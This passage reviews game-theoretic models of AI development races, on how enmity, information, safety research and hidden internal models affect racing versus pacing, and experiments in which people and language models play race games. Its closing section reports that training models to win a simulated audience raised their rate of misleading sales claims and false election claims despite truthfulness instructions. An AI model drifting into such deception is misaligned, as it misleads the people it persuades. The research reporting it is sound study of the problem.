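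More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a team's odds of winning by more. Luck also affects whether openness makes a race safer. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and riskier when it is above. If chance will probably decide the race, two evenly matched states that know each other's capabilities gain little from recklessness, so they soon become careful. In the limit without luck, the two-team formulas give a risk of about 49.5% under both public and private knowledge, so even there secrecy would not make this race safer.

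Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases show the effect in both directions. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented the panic. Sputnik, by contrast, showed everyone in 1957 that the two countries were close in space technology, and a race followed. They offer only one case for each combination of openness and distance, so the cases illustrate the model but do little to test it.

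### When better safety technology makes racers bolder

In these models, the safety level is purely a choice. Engineers can also make a given system less dangerous, but *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that this can backfire.

In their model, the two players may wait, so the race is not one-shot. Each player's knowledge has three levels and rises by chance. In each period, a player can deploy the strongest version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The strongest version is the most likely to win and, until the player reaches the top level, the most likely to cause a disaster. At the top level, the technology is perfectly safe. A disaster lowers each player's payoff by 1, and losing lowers the loser's payoff by *e*.

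In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one player starts a level ahead. If each use of the strongest version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both players can settle on waiting, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only a weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, both use the strongest version at every stage.

Suppose researchers cut that risk from 21% to 16%. Each use is now safer, but the players go from never using the strongest version to always using it. With the other values in the example, the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Even cutting the risk per use almost to 5%, the lowest the example allows, leaves the chance of eventual disaster at about 5%, slightly above the original 4%.

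This happens only if players were holding back from riskier systems. With higher enmity, they may already be using their riskiest systems, and then safety research makes them safer. Stafford and colleagues apply the warning to fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have so far hesitated to field. It applies much less to a company that already deploys everything it builds. The model also offers only a few versions of the technology, so behaviour changes in sudden jumps, whereas a developer with many small choices would probably change more gradually.

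*Safety Not Guaranteed* also differs from *Racing to the Precipice* on close races. In its model, a capable laggard that badly wants to win will gamble on technology it doesn't yet understand. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so closing the gap reduces the danger. A laggard that is too weak to win by gambling, or doesn't much mind losing, waits instead, and in that case catching up increases the danger. In both papers, a large enough lead is safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a similar result with subsidies, since a developer with enough extra resources can be careful and still win.

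### When companies divide a budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the chance of doom when AGI arrives rises.

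They also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, while with fewer firms each expects to gain. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a firm which stays out suffers in a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose five firms have equal chances at a prize worth 60, and each loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. With all five racing, the chance of catastrophe is 40%, so each expects 0.6 × 60/5 − 40, or −32.8. If one firm dropped out and the chance fell only to 38%, that firm would expect −38. It therefore stays in, although all five would be better off if nobody raced. If its departure lowered the chance to 30%, it would do better to leave. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, concluding from a model of when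 to deploy that a worse catastrophe deters nobody, because the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision. The example above suggests that this holds only while a player's own choice makes little difference to the total danger.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous when there are more. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to more safety, because its rivals then slow down too.

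### Results that depend on the assumptions

Lowering enmity never increases the danger in the three models that vary it. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold when a disaster harms only the player that caused it, and when more than two players race. The effects of other changes depend on who can cause the harm and how the prize is shared.

If losers can cause disasters too, every team has less reason to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by making the outcome depend on both the winner's and the loser's precautions. In the two-team example with no information, weighting the two equally cuts the equilibrium safety level from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%, because each team gets only half the benefit of its own caution.

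This assumption can also reverse the effect of adding competitors. Polborn (2025) assumes in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that every player deploys its own version and that the most reckless player alone determines the chance of catastrophe. The reward for a little extra recklessness is then proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*² for *N* players, which is 0.25 for two, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. With more players, a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest, but a catastrophe is just as bad. The race is therefore most dangerous with two players, at least when the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

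Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 model in which more firms mean more danger, so the disagreement comes from the models' assumptions rather than from rival schools of thought. His 2025 result also gives little reason to expect new entrants to make the race safer. The level of risk that players can sustain depends only on the player who most wants to win, so one newcomer who is more eager to win could outweigh the benefit of a larger field. It is also always an equilibrium in his model for everyone to take the maximum risk, because a player gains nothing from caution if someone else is already taking that risk.

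The assumption that only the winner can cause the disaster may be reasonable for a single leap to superintelligence. It fits today's AI industry poorly, since several companies deploy powerful models at once and any of them could have a serious accident.

The prize matters even more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of the prize from the effect of each lab bearing only part of the danger it creates. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In the main scenario, three racing labs get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs followed a common rule that served their joint interest, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

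Removing the contest for the prize while the shared danger remains closes more than 90% of that gap. Removing the contest closes less of the gap if the shared danger is dealt with first, and the average over both orders is 65%. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average is 44%. These shares partly follow from the model's setup, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to race at the assumed speed. They illustrate how much a prize could matter but don't measure how much it drives real companies.

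In Gan's model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can read what they publish too.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, likewise find that firms deploy too early when moving first brings an advantage. They also describe the opposite problem, in which firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments and too few enter the market.

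## Models in which rivals watch each other and can slow down

AI developers release several models a year, see what their rivals release, and can change speed, rather than choosing a level of caution only once. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wrote the paper in September 2026, soon after Dario Amodei had called for AI companies to pace their work, and they ask when firms that care only about profit would do so without a government's help.

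### Two firms and a safety threshold

At every moment, each of two firms picks a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year at full speed adds one unit. A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can start again at any time.

A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, there is some chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard rate, which may grow as the gap widens. Pausing doesn't end the danger immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until the threshold catches up with them.

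Until a disaster happens, firm *i* earns profits at the rate

exp(α*Aᵢ* − β*Aⱼ*),

where *Aᵢ* is its own capability and *Aⱼ* is its rival's. Progress by the firm raises its profits at the rate α, and progress by the rival lowers them at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. A disaster permanently ends the profits of both. The firms care about nothing else, so harm to other people doesn't enter their decisions.

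### Racing, pacing and three regions

The racing strategy is to go at full speed whatever happens.

The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are. If they are tied below the threshold, they race up to it and then move with it at speed *g*. If they are tied a little above it, they pause until it reaches them. If they are tied too far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader plays its best response to a rival that is chasing it, which often means pausing until the other firm catches up.

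Fudenberg and Koh count a pair of strategies as an equilibrium only if neither firm could gain by departing from it in any position, including positions the firms would never normally reach. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the result depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
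- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

At the lower cutoff, the firms' gain from racing together equals their loss. Racing makes their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) a year but exposes them to a hazard of λ a year. If the extra growth exceeds the hazard, both firms prefer to race, and no arrangement can hold them to pacing. Either firm can secure at least the joint racing payoff by racing forever, because its own capability then determines the hazard and it earns more if its rival slows down.

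Above the lower cutoff, pacing holds because the firms see and respond to each other's moves immediately. A firm that speeds up gets no time alone in the lead, so it can only start a joint race, which it likes less than joint pacing. One simple strategy that sustains pacing is for both firms to race forever after either one stops pacing.

Racing also remains an equilibrium between the lower and upper cutoffs. If two firms are tied and one will race regardless, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because its rival keeps advancing the frontier. But if a firm is slightly ahead and slows to the speed of the threshold, nobody is in danger until its rival catches up. Each week at that speed avoids a week's hazard, λ, but the leader gives up a week of extra profit growth, (1 − *g*)α. Above the upper cutoff, the avoided hazard outweighs the lost growth, so a firm that had promised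 to race whatever happened would break its promise as soon as it got ahead.

The region between the cutoffs is a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3448 per unit of current profit by racing immediately and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. The region's width is (1 − *g*)β, so it exists only because one firm's progress reduces the other's profits. Without that effect, the two cutoffs would be the same and the firms could not get stuck in the worse equilibrium.

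### A worked case

Suppose the firms discount the future at 10% a year, α − β is 0.05, *g* is 0.5, and the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold. If two firms start on the threshold and pace together, their profits grow by 2.5% a year, and the whole stream is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.025), or about 13.3, times their current annual profit. If they race together, profits grow by 5% a year but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so the stream is worth 1/(0.05 + λ) times current annual profit. The firms therefore jointly prefer pacing only when the hazard is above 2.5% a year, the level at which the two streams are worth the same.

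Two firms can both prefer an outcome that isn't an equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In this model, pacing happens to become an equilibrium at the same 2.5% hazard at which both firms start to prefer it, but only because each firm can see its rival's speed and respond without delay. Pacing is still only one of two possible outcomes until the hazard reaches the upper cutoff, which depends on α itself and not just on α − β. With the table's values, α = 0.08 and β = 0.03, the upper cutoff is 4%.

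| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibria | Chance of disaster within ten years if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.3 | 14.3 | Racing | 18% |
| 3% | 13.3 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing | 26% |
| 5% | 13.3 | 10.0 | Pacing | 39% |

At 2%, the firms race because they prefer the result to everyone slowing down, so they are not in a trap. Game theorists call this deadlock. The term also appears in the discussion of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, whose simpler model has a similar zone at very low risk.

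Racing may still be bad for the public. Each firm gains less than one extra year's profit from it, while everyone else faces an 18% chance of disaster within ten years that pacing would have avoided. Making the firms bear more of the harm would reduce this risk, but helping them coordinate would not. With a 2% annual hazard and a 10% discount rate, each dollar a firm must pay when disaster strikes costs it about 17 cents today. If each firm would also lose about six times its current annual profit in a disaster, both would prefer to pace.

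Cooperation between firms can still be unsafe. When α exceeds the sum of the discount rate and the hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in the middle region in which the firms take turns developing beyond the threshold, and both get a higher payoff than they would from pacing.

Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. At a hazard of 3%, two tied firms that are already above the threshold will pause only if the threshold will catch up with them within about 15 months. If the wait is longer, they race forever, even though both are following the pacing strategy. At 5%, they will wait up to 4.6 years. Two firms that would have paced from the threshold can therefore end up racing forever if they begin too late.

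### What faster safety research does

If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked case, the lower cutoff falls from 2.5% to 1% and the upper one from 4% to 1.6%. At a hazard of 2%, racing was the only equilibrium before, but now it is not an equilibrium at all. Faster safety progress works mainly by reducing the growth that firms give up when they pace along the rising threshold, so a smaller danger is enough to make them do it. This result is more encouraging than the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where better safety technology could tempt players into using riskier systems.

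With a constant hazard, both cutoffs fall to zero as *g* approaches 1, so racing eventually stops being an equilibrium. But a constant hazard means the full danger appears as soon as the firms cross the threshold. It may be more realistic to assume the danger starts at zero and grows with distance. Fudenberg and Koh show that if it grows in proportion to distance, racing can survive however close *g* gets to 1.

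This is because fast safety progress reduces both the extra profit from racing and the danger it adds. Racing firms' capability outgrows the threshold by only 1 − *g* a year, so it stays close to the threshold. In the worked case with *g* at 0.5, racing is an equilibrium if each unit of capability above the threshold adds no more than about 0.94 percentage points to the annual hazard. As *g* approaches 1, that limit falls only to 0.4 points. Faster safety research therefore lets firms pace in more situations, but where each unit adds little danger, they still have to trust each other to do it.

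Patience also helps when the hazard grows with distance, because the danger is greatest later in the race. With a constant hazard, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs.

### Hidden models

A developer's best internal model is usually more capable than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh include this gap by assuming that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time *L* before becoming public. The model earns money or creates danger only once it is public.

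A firm can now race for a time *L* before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps if the rival responds by racing at the same speed. The firm earns more than its rival until a disaster occurs. A longer lag makes racing more attractive compared with pacing.

In the worked case with a hazard of 3%, the firms can sustain pacing if the lag is no longer than about 5.2 years. At 3.5%, the limit is 13.9 years, and from 4% upwards the danger deters cheating however long the lag is. At 2.6%, barely above the point where the firms start to prefer pacing, the limit is 11 months. If the lag is longer than the limit, both firms still prefer joint pacing but each would cheat on it, so secrecy has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

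These limits seem long only because profits in the example change by a few percent a year. If all the example's rates were ten times as high, including the discount rate and the hazard rate, the limit of 5.2 years would fall to about six months. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress early, for example to evaluators who follow the work from inside the company.

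### Stopping for good

Slowing down is easy to reverse in this model. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which a firm that stops can never restart. In its model, the danger comes from developing the technology and ends once both firms have stopped. Its motivating example is an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

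If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both eventually stop. At some level of capability, each firm would want to stop if its rival had. Each firm knows this, so it can stop at that level and count on the other to follow.

A firm that stops first loses ground and remains in danger until its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh work out an example with a very dangerous technology, in which λ is 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and the discount rate is 0.1. Racing forever is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is shorter, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, though they may stop late because each would rather stop second.

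Faster news can make coordination harder when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Suppose each firm in the same example thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time, the firms can agree on a date and both stop, because waiting to check that the other has stopped would take too long to be worthwhile. If news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, checking becomes worthwhile, so each firm waits for the other and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If news is faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow almost at once.

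The range in which faster detection does harm depends on this deep distrust. If each firm is certain that the other is rational, faster detection makes it easier to stop. But between rivals who think the worst of each other, a partial improvement in monitoring can do harm.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that fear of being overtaken removes the value of waiting. Its model also has two players, but each makes a single irreversible decision about when to deploy artificial general intelligence. In an ordinary investment problem, a large possible loss would be a reason to wait, because waiting makes the technology safer.

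Let *V* be the value of the technology, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player. The player that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are:

- leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), whatever the size of *D*.

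For example, let *I* be 10, π be 0.8 and *D* be 200, and let the leader take everything, so *S* is 0. Leading beats following once *V* is above 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only once *V* is above 62.5. The paper calls the range between those values the suicide region, where a player deploys even though it expects to lose. At *V* = 40, the leader expects −18 and the follower expects −40, so both want to lead. If *D* doubles to 400, the region extends from 12.5 to 112.5.

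A player that trusts itself more than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system would be safe with a probability of 0.8 and its rival's with a probability of 0.7, deploying first reduces its expected loss by a tenth of *D*, which is 20 in this example. That is more than the cost of deploying, so it would deploy first even if the technology were worth nothing. This incentive grows with *D*, so the developers who most fear a catastrophe can be in the greatest hurry if they also believe they are more careful than their rivals.

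The result that catastrophe doesn't deter anyone depends on the model's assumption that the rival is about to deploy. *D* cancels because the calculation compares only deploying first with deploying second. It leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys yet, which in the example is worth 0, much better than −18. A player that was sure its rival would wait would wait too, and the size of *D* would be one of its main reasons. The paper acknowledges this assumption and contrasts its setting with that of Abraham and colleagues, whose players can still decide whether to start a race.

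The probability of a catastrophe doesn't cancel out completely, either. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the value at which leading beats following rises from 12.5 to 25, because a less safe system is less likely to win anything. This weakens the paper's prediction that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of a global disaster, would not slow the race. In this model, an accident might change nothing if it only made people think a catastrophe would be worse, but it would make both players wait for a larger prize if it convinced them that their systems were less likely to work safely.

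### Which assumptions produce the disagreement

In both models, the players are selfish and would all suffer in a disaster, but the models differ in almost everything else that affects the decision to slow down.

| | Pacing model | Preemption model |
|---|---|---|
| **What a player chooses** | A speed, which it can change at any time | When to deploy, once and for all |
| **What a small lead is worth** | Slightly higher profits | Nearly the whole prize |
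| **What the rival will do** | Respond to what the player does | Deploy soon in any case |
| **What a player gains by waiting** | Safety, if the rival waits too | Nothing, because the rival won't wait |
| **Effect of a costlier or likelier disaster** | Makes pacing easier to sustain | A costlier one has no effect, and a likelier one raises the prize needed |

In all the models, a firm tied with a rival that will race whatever happens should race too. The models differ on whether the rival can be persuaded to stop, which depends largely on the size of the prize. In the preemption example, if the follower got four ninths of the value, players would wait until *V* reached 112.5, the point at which deploying benefits them jointly. If they shared the value equally, neither would have any reason to go first.

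The AI industry currently resembles the pacing model more closely on these points. Several companies sell comparable models, they all earn money from them, and a company that falls a few months behind can catch up. The preemption model fits a developer that expects its next system to give it lasting control over everyone else. That developer is in the last round of a repeated game, so no threat of future racing can restrain it. The same companies could therefore pace successfully for years and then sprint when they thought such a system was near. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts a similar shift in the effect of monitoring, which calms the race while both sides are far from the goal but may lead a laggard to deploy an unsafe system in self-defence when it sees its rival about to win.

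The pacing model also makes restraint look easier than it is. It assumes two firms that both know the hazard, where the safety threshold is and how fast it is rising. Real developers disagree about all three. A firm that honestly believes the threshold is higher than its rival thinks will appear to be cheating, and under the simple strategy described above, one such misunderstanding starts a permanent race.

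A laggard in the pacing model also can't cause a disaster, because only the leader's capability affects the risk, so catching up is harmless. If a laggard could gamble on risky technology, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues, a leader that slowed down would give it a chance to win by gambling.

### Why information about rivals can help or harm

Armstrong and colleagues found that more knowledge could make a race more dangerous in the one-shot models, but in the pacing model, seeing the rival's progress sooner never makes restraint harder. The results differ because the information is about different things and arrives at different times.

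In a one-shot race, the teams learn how capable their rival is and then choose their precautions once. Two teams that discover they are almost level both take fewer precautions, and neither can react to what the other does next. Teams can also learn that they have no need to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

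In the pacing model, a firm learns what its rival is doing while it can still respond. Neither firm has much to gain by speeding up, because both know the other can speed up too. Being tied makes restraint easier, the opposite of its effect in a one-shot race. Tied firms are the ones that can move along the safety threshold together, because a slightly larger effort would raise profits only slightly and prompt an immediate response.

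So learning how strong a rival is can tempt a developer to cut corners, while seeing how the rival behaves can reassure it. *Racing to Ruin* adds that even news about a rival's behavior can do harm if the firms barely trust each other and the news arrives just fast enough to make waiting for proof attractive.

In practice, one disclosure often contains both kinds of information. A company that publishes the test results of its best internal model shows whether it has kept to an agreed pace and how close its rivals are to overtaking it. An outside evaluator could partly separate the two by confirming that the company had stayed below an agreed limit without publishing how far below. This would give rivals the reassurance they need to keep pacing and less of the detail that might tempt them to sprint.

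## Experiments with people and language models

The race models so far mostly assume that players work out their best reply. Real players may instead copy whoever seems to be succeeding, or react to a rival out of fear or habit. Researchers have put people and AI language models into simplified races to see how they behave. One of these experiments is based on a model in which players only imitate.

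### A race in which players copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a population of virtual developers who race in pairs. A Safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An Unsafe developer skips them and moves at a higher speed *s*, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers sometimes compare results and tend to adopt the strategy that earned more.

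When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than income along the way, and developers can face a prisoner's dilemma. The model measures earnings per unit of time, so a developer that finishes 1.5 times as fast gets 1.5 times as much. If *s* is 1.5 and the chance of a setback is 50%, two Safe developers get 0.5 each and two Unsafe developers get 0.375 each. An Unsafe developer gets 0.75 against a Safe one, which gets almost nothing.

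When the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33% here, developers all earn more if everyone is Safe than if everyone is Unsafe. But Safe behaviour tends to spread only when the chance is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between these values, developers drift towards Unsafe behaviour, which leaves them all worse off. Above 67% the game is a stag hunt, because an Unsafe developer no longer gains by exploiting a Safe one. Unsafe behaviour can still spread there, since a Safe developer that meets an Unsafe one earns nothing. With five developers in each race, the harmful range extends from 33% to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include an Unsafe developer.

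In long races, by contrast, income along the way matters most, and developers who start Safe and then copy their rival can hold off Unsafe ones fairly easily. In one example, they can do so at any risk above 25%, although all the developers would earn more by being Unsafe at any risk below 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings, so their conclusion doesn't apply to accidents that hurt the public.

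### People in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned this model into an online game for pairs of paid volunteers. Each volunteer ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development every round, without seeing the other's choice until both had decided. Safe moved the company 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit of money if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

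Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser always kept its small earnings.

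The table gives one player's expected earnings if each player makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, both players do slightly better if both race. At 60% and 90%, these fixed strategies form a stag hunt. But players could also change their choices during the race, so they still had a reason to choose Unsafe even at 90%. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice in a nine-round race was enough to win the whole prize. It carried only a 10% chance of a setback, so it was worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying Safe.

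### What the volunteers did

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected more Safe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected volunteers' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people behaved differently from the original model. From the second round on, volunteers chose Unsafe 64% of the time in that group and 56% of the time in the groups with maximums of 60% and 90%. The difference between the 10% group and the others is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions that control for volunteers' characteristics. The comparison is also weaker because the groups took part at different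 times and came from different places. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

The findings about rivals come from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after their planned tests failed. The analyses used 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. In the fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002), enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. This estimate applies to a player who had just chosen Safe and whose position in the race was average.

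The evidence about falling behind is much weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step further behind (coefficient on lead −0.296, *p* = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, the coefficient was −0.238 and not significant. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect reversed, and players further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

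The result about rivals is also weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair its own general tendency to choose Unsafe. In that regression, the coefficient for the rival's previous move was only 0.282 (*p* = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations isolates the effect of one move on the next. A better test would have some volunteers play against a computer that chose Unsafe at random moments.

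The experiment also doesn't show that competition made people reckless, because every volunteer had a rival. Researchers would need a comparison group playing alone for the same rewards to measure how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay in each round.

### Private setbacks and shared disasters

In this game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, and only if that player wins or ties. A real company that has to recall a faulty product is in a similar position. A catastrophe that also harmed rivals would change the incentives.

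Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and a rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who also always chooses Unsafe ties and expects 6.8 units after allowing for the setback. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe afterwards finishes half a step behind but keeps 16.6 units for certain in a nine-round race, because the loser avoids the setback. Losing would not offer this protection in a race towards an AI that might kill everyone, because the loser would die too.

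If the danger were shared, people might be more careful, because those who were behind would have more to lose from their own recklessness. They might also give up on caution once a rival had created most of the danger. Han and colleagues' model doesn't show which effect would be stronger. Spreading the loss to Safe rivals made little difference in the model's short races, but only because a Safe developer that met an Unsafe one had almost nothing left to lose. The experiment is therefore better evidence about ordinary business risks than about extinction.

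### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han joined a larger team that gave the same game to language models. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared seven models with the human volunteers. Each model played against a copy of itself. These are the shares of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
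|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

The models behaved very differently from one another, which an average can hide. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which was the better choice for the pair in both cases. GPT-5-nano mostly chose Safe at every level of risk. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but a rival's last move, the best predictor of a person's next choice, was of little use in predicting the model's.

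People also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. The human volunteers produced all eleven, while the Claude Opus 5 games examined all fell into just two. A company that tested a safety agreement on simulated rivals could therefore miss much of what real people would do.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Telling a model to act as a risk-seeking executive rather than a very cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured taste for risk had almost no effect on their choices. The two results aren't really comparable, since one concerns an instruction and the other a trait, but they show how easily a researcher can produce a reckless or a careful artificial developer.

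A model can also answer without following the game. Pham and colleagues gave their main comprehension test to a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Stronger models may do much better, but without the same test it is hard to tell whether a model is using a strategy or just tends to pick one word.

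### Dilemmas taken from AI risks

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of games. They had GPT-5.1 write stories about risks from a public database and kept 1,535 that fitted one of six simple games. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Fifteen models each played both sides.

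On average, the models made the choices that maximised the two sides' total payoff 61% of the time. An earlier version of the benchmark, with 2,009 stories, gave 62%, according to the EuroSafeAI Lab. The average was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas, 57% in stag hunts and 77% in chicken. Scores varied widely between models. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 98% and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2%.

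A low score in a stag hunt suggests distrust, but a model that defects in a prisoner's dilemma is choosing the option with the higher stated payoff for itself. Its score therefore depends partly on whether it treats the story as a moral question or as a game to win, which the wording can change. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories lowered the share of socially best choices in prisoner's dilemmas and chicken by 10.6 percentage points on average. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

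The team also tested five remedies on six models by adding text to the stories. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side helped most, raising the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points overall, and in chicken they increased mutual crashes from 6% to 38%. Letting the two sides exchange messages increased crashes to 26%. Crashes rose in both cases because models often drove straight when they expected the other side to swerve. Game theory predicts that reassurance carries this risk in chicken.

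These results are little evidence of how well a real mediator would work. The models were only told in a sentence that one existed, while companies would have to choose the mediator, give it access to their secrets and trust it to keep them.

### Training models to win an audience

Competition can also change a model through training. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), whose title borrows from Alexander's essay, describes an experiment in which two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and, in one method, also on the audience's reasons.

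Training generally made the models more persuasive. In the best results for each task, they beat their untrained versions in about 56% of sales contests, 55% of elections and 58% of social media contests, where 50% would be a tie. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for problems. The table shows how often it found them before and after training with the audience's reasons.

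| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| False election claims | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
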